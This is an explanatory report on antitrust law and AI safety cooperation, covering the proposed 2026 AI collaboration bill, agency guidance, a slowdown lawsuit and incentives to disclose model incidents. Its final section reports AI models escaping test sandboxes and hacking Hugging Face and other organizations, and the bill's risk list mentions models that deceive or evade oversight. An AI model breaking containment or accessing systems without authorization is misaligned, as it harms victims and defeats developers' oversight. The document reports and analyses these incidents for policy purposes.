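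OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. It says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop competing unilaterally, but presumably needs the other company's consent to assist it, and that doing both could look like an agreement to restrict output.

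### The evidence that antitrust deters sharing

The most specific evidence is Meserole's testimony to Congress that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. A lawyer who knew the cases would advise roughly the same caution, because countering distillers together could mean a joint refusal to sell or a coordinated delay, whereas identifying them is an exchange of information about fraud.

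AI companies have also asked for guidance. In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, Anthropic wrote that clarity on antitrust would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have suggested for years that antitrust hinders cooperation on security. It also reports that employees of leading developers often say so off the record, and cite their own lawyers' advice as a central reason developers do not cooperate more.

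In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious in-house lawyers were unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees of different companies. The prediction was partly right. The Forum's members signed their 2025 sharing agreement without a safe harbor, but only after long work with their lawyers. The prediction still applies to a researcher who finds something the agreement does not cover, or who wants to warn a company outside the Forum.

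This sort of caution can discourage sharing that would be legal. The rule of reason depends on the facts, so a lawyer has to learn what the researcher wants to send, to whom, and what the recipient might do with it. This may take several meetings, and the researcher may decide not to send the warning at all.

### The evidence that developers have more room

Developers have cooperated when they wanted to. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two close competitors, tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have limited the tests to public models for fear of regulators. That is possible, but OpenAI would have had good reason to keep its unreleased models away from Anthropic even without antitrust law.

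Anthropic went further in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 selected companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, early access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. The companies agreed to share information and best practices. Singh argues that this could violate section 1 because partners can secure their products before smaller competitors can, and a court might see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with those left out.

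Singh's argument supports both sides. She reports no conflicts of interest and does not want an exemption, so her view that the risk is real deserves some weight. But Anthropic went ahead with a program that was legally riskier than sharing jailbreaks, so fear of antitrust evidently did not prevent cooperation that the company considered important.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting joint work on safety. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

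Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which they describe their plans and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. But Singh notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the department issued several letters on an expedited timetable to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines.

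Developers would not need a separate letter for each warning, either. When the Electric Power Research Institute asked about sharing cyber threat information in 2000, the department reviewed the whole program once. The Forum could describe what its members want to share and what they will leave out, and members could then share quickly within those limits. A review would be much less useful to two researchers whose companies have no existing arrangement.

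The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers protection that does not depend on an agency's intentions. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture are liable for actual damages rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the law covers testing and the exchange of research information. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

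Just Security considers this route mostly unavailable because it requires a formal contract, which does not suit fast-moving research. That objection is fair for a phone call about a new jailbreak, but less persuasive for the Forum, whose members have already signed an agreement and share information under it.

Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests, because existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection agree that ordinary antitrust principles can handle legitimate cooperation, although many would welcome guidance. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much harder to defend than sharing information. Experts who think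 the existing rules can handle that would presumably worry even less about developers sharing information about a jailbreak.

### How strong is the deterrent?

Nearly all the evidence comes from interested parties. The Forum speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security authors helped to develop one. Felstead works at a center devoted to law and AI risk and favors cooperation. Miller practices at V&E, a law firm, and such firms advise companies on the procedures he recommends. The Chamber is a business lobby. Company lawyers know best which warnings they have blocked, but their advice is confidential, and Just Security does not identify a specific case.

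Developers also have commercial reasons not to share safety information, which they might prefer not to mention. Citing legal risk sounds more respectable and supports the case for a law they want. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Just Security itself acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

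Section 1 gives developers little reason to withhold information they could safely publish, so their silence about it more likely reflects commercial motives than legal fear. Antitrust better explains their silence about information they can share only in private, such as a working jailbreak or a list of suspicious accounts.

Some companies still cited antitrust as a reason not to share cyber threat information years after the 2015 Act exempted such sharing, so the fear of antitrust liability does not come entirely from the law.

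Antitrust law therefore probably does more to slow and narrow sharing among developers than to prevent it. It seems to matter most for informal contacts between researchers, for companies outside the Forum, and for plans to act together on shared information. It seems to matter little when the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks under their agreement.

### The withdrawn guidelines and the inquiry of 2026

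In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which had given companies some reassurance. The guidelines, issued in 2000, explained how the agencies analyzed joint projects and described "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. According to Felstead, the agencies withdrew them because they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, dissented. The agencies offered no replacement, and Mondaq reports that they encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and cases.

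The withdrawal probably hurt AI developers less than Just Security implies. The general safety zone covered competitors that together had no more than 20 percent of a market, which would hardly have helped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic was also asking for clarity while the guidelines were in force, and the Forum's members signed their agreement about three months after the withdrawal. Developers mainly lost a general statement that competitors sometimes need to work together, which a cautious lawyer could have cited.

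In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into whether new guidance would be valuable and what it should contain. The topics included emerging technologies and data sharing, as well as older subjects such as joint licensing. The agencies later extended the comment deadline to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI security. According to Just Security, they included RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute, through which the article's authors had worked. The administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate better against distillation.

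The antitrust agencies were slow to respond. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still revising their approach. Later that summer, Just Security wrote that they had issued nothing on AI security, whereas an antitrust policy statement and the 2015 Act had both come within 20 months in 2014 and 2015. In September, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem. In November, the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

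Ferguson said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this his personal opinion, though developers might have expected sympathy from him after his 2024 dissent. His remarks were about an exemption, and he could oppose one and still approve a statement that exchanging jailbreaks is legal.

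### What guidance cannot do

Even generous agency guidance would leave developers exposed to other plaintiffs. An agency's guidelines describe how it intends to use its own power to bring cases. They cannot change the Sherman Act, which Congress wrote and courts interpret. Congress also gave private parties the right to sue without an agency's permission. Felstead cites the FTC's observation that businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits.

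State attorneys general can also sue despite federal guidance, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws, which a federal agency cannot suspend by policy statement. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive, and a clear statement that sharing a jailbreak is harmless would help the defense, but the company would still have to defend itself. The agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024. A business review letter has the same weaknesses, and the Justice Department can still change its position after issuing one.

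Congress can bind all these plaintiffs by statute. It did so for joint research by limiting damages to actual losses, and for cyber threat indicators through the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Private plaintiffs have already brought an antitrust case against AI developers. On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They are seeking triple damages and a court order to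 stop the alleged conduct.

The complaint rests on public statements. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs call the essay an offer and the responses an acceptance. They also point to a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the filing cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

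The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors agreed, because companies often act alike for their own reasons. An executive who praises a competitor's essay has not necessarily promised anything. Lehane's remark that the companies had been working together for weeks shows contact, but working together on safety is not the same as promising to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

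If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, though, their legal theory is conventional. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to competitors settling the pace of AI development among themselves, but not to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer shares the fear that AI could escape human control and kill people, and argues that this is why private agreements between profit-seeking companies should not govern its safety.

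The suit is about a slowdown, so it has little bearing on whether developers may exchange jailbreaks or signs of misuse. It could still make their lawyers more cautious. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could ask for messages between the companies' safety teams. A friendly exchange about test results might be embarrassing if it appeared alongside a discussion of release dates.

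The plaintiffs also use the companies' concern about the law as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Stan explains that the plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. A court may reject that reasoning, since careful companies should ask whether something is legal. Until a court does, a developer that wants official advice has a reason to ask before it starts cooperating, and to keep any mention of pace out of the request.

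## What would an AI version of the Act say, and who opposes it?

The 2026 AI collaboration bill would let AI developers exchange information about a short list of severe risks without violating antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit their models because of those risks. Most of the opposition is to this second permission, which has no counterpart in the 2015 Act. The bill also borrows less from the Act than its sponsors suggest, since it copies the antitrust provisions but leaves out nearly everything else, including the protection from other lawsuits.

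### The six risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for AI to do at least one of the following:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that significantly threatens national security
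- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on public health or safety
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, test, contain or shut down the AI
- improve itself or other AI autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above
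- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The definition includes the word "potential", so developers can act before anything has happened. The item on weapons fills the largest gap in the 2015 Act, which does not cover a user who asks a model for help with a pathogen.

The item on oversight covers dangerous model behavior, including "deceptive" and "evasive" activity. A model that hid its abilities from its testers would qualify even if it never broke into a computer. A loss of oversight counts only if the person or agency that lost it had the authority or responsibility to exercise it, so a thief's failure to control a stolen model would not count.

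Self-improvement is not a covered risk by itself. If a model speeds up its developer's research, the developer would still have to connect the speedup to a weapon, a loss of oversight or another listed harm.

Distillation is the sponsors' main example, but showing that it qualifies could be complicated. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are companies, so an American developer relying on the first item might have to show that the Chinese state controls or directs them. The developer could instead rely on the last item, whose definition of unauthorized access includes systematic querying designed to copy a model's capabilities, and argue that a copy without safeguards would help people build weapons. It would need the same argument against an American startup that distilled its model.

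The bill would not protect warnings about many ordinary harms, such as romance scams or chatbots that encourage users to hurt themselves.

### Sharing, delaying and proving the purpose

The bill's first exemption covers organizations that "provide or exchange information or assistance" about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers. The exemption is open to any "non-Federal entity", a term from the 2015 Act that includes cloud companies, universities and state governments. A company that receives information must use it for AI security and must have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For example, it might let its security team, but not its sales staff, see a competitor's test results.

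The bill's other exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before the delay begins, the companies must notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require a report when it ends.

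Both exemptions require an "exclusive purpose", but the bill lets an "insubstantial part" of an action serve another purpose. Developers who stop a Chinese company from copying their models protect both national security and their own revenue. A court would have to decide whether protecting revenue was one of their purposes or only a welcome effect, and an executive's email might be the deciding evidence.

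The company has to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it must show that both are more likely than not. The exemption is an *affirmative defense*, which a defendant raises after being sued. Courts usually decide such defenses after both sides have exchanged evidence, so a developer that acted properly might still spend years in litigation. The bill is therefore less likely to reassure cautious lawyers, which was the main value of the 2015 antitrust exemption.

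The bill repeats most of the 2015 Act's list of conduct that remains illegal: price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices or costs. It drops customer lists and plans for future competition. There are good reasons for this, since developers exchange parts of their customer lists when they compare suspicious accounts and have to discuss their next releases when they plan a delay, but a cartel would also want to discuss both subjects.

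The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) states that the bill "explicitly prohibits" the conduct on its list, but this applies only to the sharing exemption. A price agreement would still not be protected as a delay, because it does not delay or limit any AI. A boycott is harder to classify. If three developers agreed to refuse a proxy service, the sharing exemption would not cover them, but they could notify the Justice Department and call the agreement a limit on the "use" of their models.

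Finally, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction ordering the companies to stop. The bill gives them no defense against one if they fail to prove their purpose. Even if they prove it, the Attorney General can win by showing that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Showing harm to competition is not enough. But the covered risks include Chinese development of dangerous AI, so a Justice Department that believed a pause was helping China catch up could seek an injunction on that ground.

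### What the bill leaves out

*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the legislation as tracking the 2015 Act. The table shows how closely the bill matches the Act.

| Subject | 2015 Act | 2026 AI collaboration bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Threats to information systems and the information in them | Six severe AI risks |
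| Who gets the antitrust exemption | Private entities | Any non-federal entity |
| Required purpose | A cybersecurity purpose | Good faith and an exclusive AI security purpose |
| Burden of proof for the antitrust exemption | Not specified | On the company |
| Joint delays | Not covered | Covered after written notice |
| Protection from other lawsuits | For monitoring and sharing | None |
| Conflicting privacy laws | Overridden | Unchanged |
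| Personal information | Sharer must remove known, irrelevant details | No rule |
| Government sharing system | AIS | None |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Indicators and defensive measures shared with the government | Notices of delay only |
| Limit on use by regulators | Yes | For notices of delay only |
| Sunset | Yes, with repeated short renewals | None |

The missing liability protection matters most when a warning is wrong. Suppose a developer wrongly warns a competitor that a biologist may be building a weapon, and both companies ban her. If they acted in good faith, the bill would protect them from antitrust liability, but she could still sue for defamation or for breach of the developer's promises about her data. This is fairer to her than the 2015 Act's instruction to dismiss cases promptly. It also means company lawyers would still have to review such warnings.

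Leaving privacy law alone similarly limits the bill. It covers weapons, but it would not let a developer warn a competitor by sending a user's conversation if the Stored Communications Act forbids it. The bill removes the antitrust obstacle to that warning but no other legal obstacles. However, it largely avoids Senator Wyden's 2015 complaint because it does not set aside anyone's privacy rights.

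A rule on personal information would still have been sensible, because the bill does not require anyone to remove an innocent person's name from the account records that developers may exchange. The internal controls limit what the recipient does with the information, but not how much the sender shares.

The absence of a government system could be an advantage, given the record of AIS, but the government also gets no information except notices of delay. Whitesides's office lists places where companies could coordinate, including the Frontier Model Forum and two federal bodies, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a developer gave its test results to either federal body, the bill would not protect it from public-records requests or from regulators. The developer would have to rely on older exemptions, or on the 2015 Act if the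 results qualified as cyber threat indicators.

The bill keeps the notices of delay secret, and the Justice Department may use them only to decide whether to seek injunctions and to seek them. Secrecy protects details that could help an attacker, but it also means that customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the leading companies had agreed to wait. A notice might describe a model that could help someone make nerve gas, yet the bill does not require the antitrust lawyers who receive it to consult anyone with expertise in chemical weapons.

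The bill has no sunset, so developers could rely on the exemption for longer than a few months, which companies cannot currently do with the 2015 Act. But Congress would also have no scheduled occasion to reconsider the exemption. The bill requires no reports from inspectors general or anyone else, which is a serious omission in a law that would let competitors limit their output.

The bill improves on the 2015 Act in one technical respect. The 2015 exemption applies to state antitrust laws only if they are "consistent" with federal law, so a state could argue that the exemption does not apply to its own stricter law. Under the new bill, a state law counts as consistent to the extent that it does not conflict with federal law, which makes that argument harder.

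### A weapons ring and a six-week delay

Suppose a developer called Alder finds five accounts that are piecing together instructions for a nerve agent. All five use the same payment card. Alder warns its competitor Birch, and the two later decide to hold back their next models for six weeks while they build a better filter.

| Step | Clause that governs it | What the companies must show |
|---|---|---|
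| Alder sends Birch the card details and network addresses | Information exchange, section 3(a)(1) | Good faith and the exclusive purpose of countering the weapons risk |
| Birch searches its records and bans two accounts | Duties of recipients, section 3(b) | Use for AI security only, and reasonable internal controls |
| They compare how much their unreleased models would help the ring | Information exchange, section 3(a)(1) | The same as for the warning, with each now also a recipient |
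| They agree to wait six weeks | Joint delay, section 3(a)(2) | Written notice before the delay starts, and the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk |
| A subscriber sues both for triple damages | Affirmative defense, section 3(c) | That good faith and exclusive purpose are more likely than not |
| The Attorney General asks a court to end the delay | Injunctions, section 4 | The same, though the Attorney General can still win by proving that the delay increases risk overall |

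Alder should leave the users' messages out of its warning, because the bill does not change the law on disclosing them. Birch should decide for itself whether to ban its two accounts, because a plaintiff could call an agreement between the companies to ban them a boycott.

The delay carries more legal risk than the warning. Alder and Birch have to tell the Justice Department that the danger is help with chemical weapons, and specify which models they will hold back and for how long. In court, their best evidence would be test results from before the agreement and records showing that engineers were working on the filter. They would not have to prove that the filter worked, or that six weeks was the shortest delay that would have been enough.

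Now suppose that Birch's model was already behind schedule, and a Birch executive wrote in an email that the pause would stop Alder from taking Birch's customers. A court might find that a substantial part of Birch's purpose was commercial. Birch would then lose the exemption, although the subscriber would still have to prove an antitrust violation. The outcome for Alder, which knew nothing of the email, is less clear. The clause on the burden of proof concerns each company's own actions, which suggests that Alder could keep its defense. But the exemption for delays covers agreements made for an exclusive purpose, and Birch also had a commercial purpose.

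If the filter took longer than expected, the companies would be wise to send a new notice before extending the delay, because the first one described a six-week restriction.

### Two attempts to use the defense bill

The sponsors first tried to put the exemption into the annual defense bill. On June 18, 2026, Latta offered an amendment to the House version. The amendment listed nearly the same risks but gave the antitrust agencies more power. Companies planning a delay would have had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC. Either could have ended the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

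Schiff and Banks filed a Senate amendment on July 13. The Congressional Record prints it in full under the heading *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Their version required notice only to the Attorney General. It was one of 108 amendments senators filed that day, and the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which kept it available for a later vote. The next day, the defense bill itself failed a procedural vote.

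Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier that year. Gold described this as a past attempt, so the provision was apparently no longer in the bill by then. The House amendment probably failed too, because Latta joined the others in introducing a separate bill on July 23, the day after the House passed its defense bill.

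The separate July bill is more permissive about delays than the two amendments. The amendments protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, which arguably covered discussions but not a binding agreement. The bill protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". It also leaves out the FTC and drops Latta's provision that let the agencies end the exemption by their own finding, so ending it would require persuading a judge. These changes give companies more certainty but also make the bill easier to attack.

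The sponsors drew little attention to the provision that would let companies agree to delay a model. The summary from Banks's office covers theft, distillation, weapons and loss of control, but not delays. Senator Adam Schiff's office refers only to notice before "any coordinated action". Whitesides's office does mention delays.

The bill attracted six more House cosponsors from both parties. Its supporters range from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk. Google was the only leading AI developer among the endorsers that Whitesides's office named. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists the Senate bill as introduced, the first legislative stage. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

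### The dispute in September and October

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown and an antitrust exemption to permit it, which shifted the public argument away from Chinese distillation. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15 that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He added that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Godoy called his remarks the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360 describes the request as one for a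 broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Two Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption on the same day as Ferguson. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposted their remarks from Politico. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of using fear to lock in a monopoly. "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't," he said. Josh Hawley of Missouri said there was "no world in which I will consent" to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

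Cruz and Hawley spoke at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee, which normally handles antitrust bills. Hawley's wording also matters because he could block a quick vote, as Rand Paul did with the renewal of the 2015 Act. The sponsors would then need to get floor time or attach their bill to another large one.

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was willing to start joint safety work without an exemption. This weakens the argument that developers cannot cooperate without a new law, at least for the kind of work OpenAI had in mind, but it does not show that OpenAI's lawyers would approve an agreement to delay a model.

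At the end of September, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which Trump called "morally" binding. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed it, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", and wanted Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). An agreement to delay a model would be another form of self-regulation, though she was not discussing the collaboration bill. Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an exemption a ruse, also offered a way to structure safety talks until they see better leadership in Washington.

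### The objection that the bill would permit a cartel

Critics have mostly attacked the general idea of an exemption, but they could make a stronger case from the bill's text.

A cartel makes money by restricting what its members sell, and a joint pause by AI developers would have the same appeal. Developers spend enormous sums on new models that competition makes obsolete within months. If the leading companies all paused, each could earn money from its old model for longer without losing customers to a better one, and they could postpone some of their spending. No developer could get these benefits by pausing alone.

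Under the bill, these companies would need only a covered risk and a letter. Any advanced model has some potential to help with a cyberattack, so they could always name a risk. The companies also hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. The bill requires them to sincerely intend to reduce the risk, but people whose salaries depend on a company can sincerely believe that what is good for it is also safe. The bill does not require the risk to be serious or the delay to be necessary.

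The letter would go to one official, who could not publish it. Customers would see only that new models were arriving more slowly. The companies would have a lawful reason to discuss test results and release dates, and those discussions might let them coordinate on other matters without an explicit agreement. One antitrust expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

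Normally, a new competitor could spoil such a scheme by releasing a better model during the pause. Ferguson argues that few newcomers could do this if the same companies also obtained regulations that only they could afford to follow.

### The sponsors' reply

Supporters answer that a cartel would be foolish to use this bill. The cartel would have to describe its plan in writing to the officials who prosecute cartels and, if anyone sued, prove that profit was no more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. If it couldn't prove this, it would face the usual penalties, and its written description would be evidence of an agreement. Just Security concludes that abuse is "highly unlikely". In a statement published by Banks's office, Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, admits that sharing between rivals can threaten competition but considers the exemption "well crafted"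 to minimize that danger.

They also answer Cruz's suggestion that worried companies should just stop. A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors that may be less careful, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down. Just Security calls this a collective-action problem. An agreement can solve it, as can a law that applies to everyone.

The reply is convincing for information sharing. A list of stolen payment cards would do little to help companies raise prices, and internal controls can keep it away from the people who set prices. The reply is weaker for delays. The safeguards would probably catch companies that used safety as a pretext, especially if their emails revealed it, but they would not catch companies that believed their own arguments and waited longer than the danger justified. The Attorney General could not end such a delay just because it harmed customers.

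### The case for guidance

Many antitrust experts would prefer agency guidance to a new law, and virtually none of those on the Chamber's panel wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One said that agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance, whereas a statute may lock in rules that technology soon makes obsolete. Another recommended a business review letter but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A third wanted the government to regulate dangerous models in advance, saying the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

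Others had already proposed what guidance might contain. In published comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked the agencies to include a safe harbor for AI safety and security in their new guidelines. A piece in Lawfare suggests that the agencies state they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. An article in ProMarket argues that asking the regulator first would help keep well-meant cooperation from harming competition.

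Guidance cannot bind private plaintiffs or states, but it could come sooner than a law, and the two are compatible. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute both asked the agencies for guidance and endorsed the bill. The Chamber's panel is weaker evidence against the bill than it may seem, because the Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, not about exchanging jailbreaks.

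### Could Congress pass the sharing provision alone?

Congress could easily separate the two exemptions by deleting the paragraph on delays and the rules about notices, and the rest of the bill would still work. The result would be closer to the 2015 Act, whose antitrust exemption covers only information and assistance. It would also lose little of what the endorsers praised, since nearly all their published statements are about sharing threat information and coordinating defenses.

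The sponsors would give up a possible way to counter distillation. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is studying whether releasing models only to trusted customers at first could restore some of that lead. Companies with comparable models would have to do this together. A two-month restriction could matter a lot when the lead is only 4 to 7 months, though American customers would have to wait too.

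Sharing information and delaying releases are also harder to separate in practice than in a statute. If one developer tells another that its next model can design nerve agents and will therefore come out late, the second may decide to wait too, even without an agreement. A sharing-only bill could reduce this problem by restoring the 2015 Act's exclusion for information about future competitive plans. The first developer could then warn the second about the nerve agents but not discuss its release date. Congress would also have to decide whether developers may jointly refuse to deal with a proxy service that has defrauded all of them, because a bill limited to sharing would treat that refusal as a boycott.

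A sharing-only bill would answer most of Ferguson's objection, which was to companies that want to slow their industry while regulating its newcomers. It might not satisfy Hawley, who ruled out any exemption. Congress could then consider delays separately and on stricter terms. It could require approval from an agency able to judge the danger, limit each delay to a couple of months, and require that the notice be published once the model is released.

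## Would voluntary sharing bring out dangerous behavior by developers' own models?

Voluntary reports would probably bring out some dangerous model behavior, but developers would have strong reasons not to report the worst of it. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers or misused their websites. Most of these disclosures came after a victim, a government tester or another developer's announcement prompted them. Protections like those in the 2015 Act would not lead to much more disclosure, because a developer that reports on its own model has more to fear than a bank that reports an attacker.

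### Reporting an attacker and reporting oneself

A cyber threat indicator usually describes someone outside the company that shares it. A bank that shares the address of a criminal's server is a victim, and at most it admits that the criminal got in. A developer that reports dangerous model behavior is describing a fault in its own product or testing.

Suppose a developer finds that its model copied files from a hospital's server during a test. Its lawyer would worry about reporting this, because the hospital would learn whom to sue and get much of the proof, including when the developer noticed and what it did next. A regulator could also use the report to ask whether the developer's safety claims had been true. The bank also takes some of these risks when it shares its warning, but it can at least blame the criminal.

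Business customers may also prefer a model with no reported incidents, even though its developer may not have looked for any. A competitor that stays silent can then present itself as the more reliable supplier, while learning from others' reports how to make its own tests safer. A company that receives a server address from a bank also gets a warning without sharing anything in return, but it can't use the address to take the bank's customers.

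The developer also has to look for the problem. A bank under attack has a strong reason to search its network, but a developer that searches millions of old test records for misconduct by its models may find only legal liabilities. A law that protects reports does not reward anyone for searching.

Developers do have some incentives to report. The victim may trace the intrusion, or an employee may reveal it, and a concealed incident is likely to hurt a company more than one it announced. Developers also know that a disaster at a competitor could bring strict regulation on all of them. These incentives are strongest when a developer expects someone to find out anyway.

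### Who learned what, and when

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams had already seen unauthorized internet access around May 26. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that somebody had taken over an internal software service. It told the software's maker about the flaw the next day and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what the models had been doing.

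The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face shut them out, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing its source. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

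On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's models had carried out the breach. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the models had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and said that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on July 21.

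That announcement led to others. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations (PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

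Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it while assembling records for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

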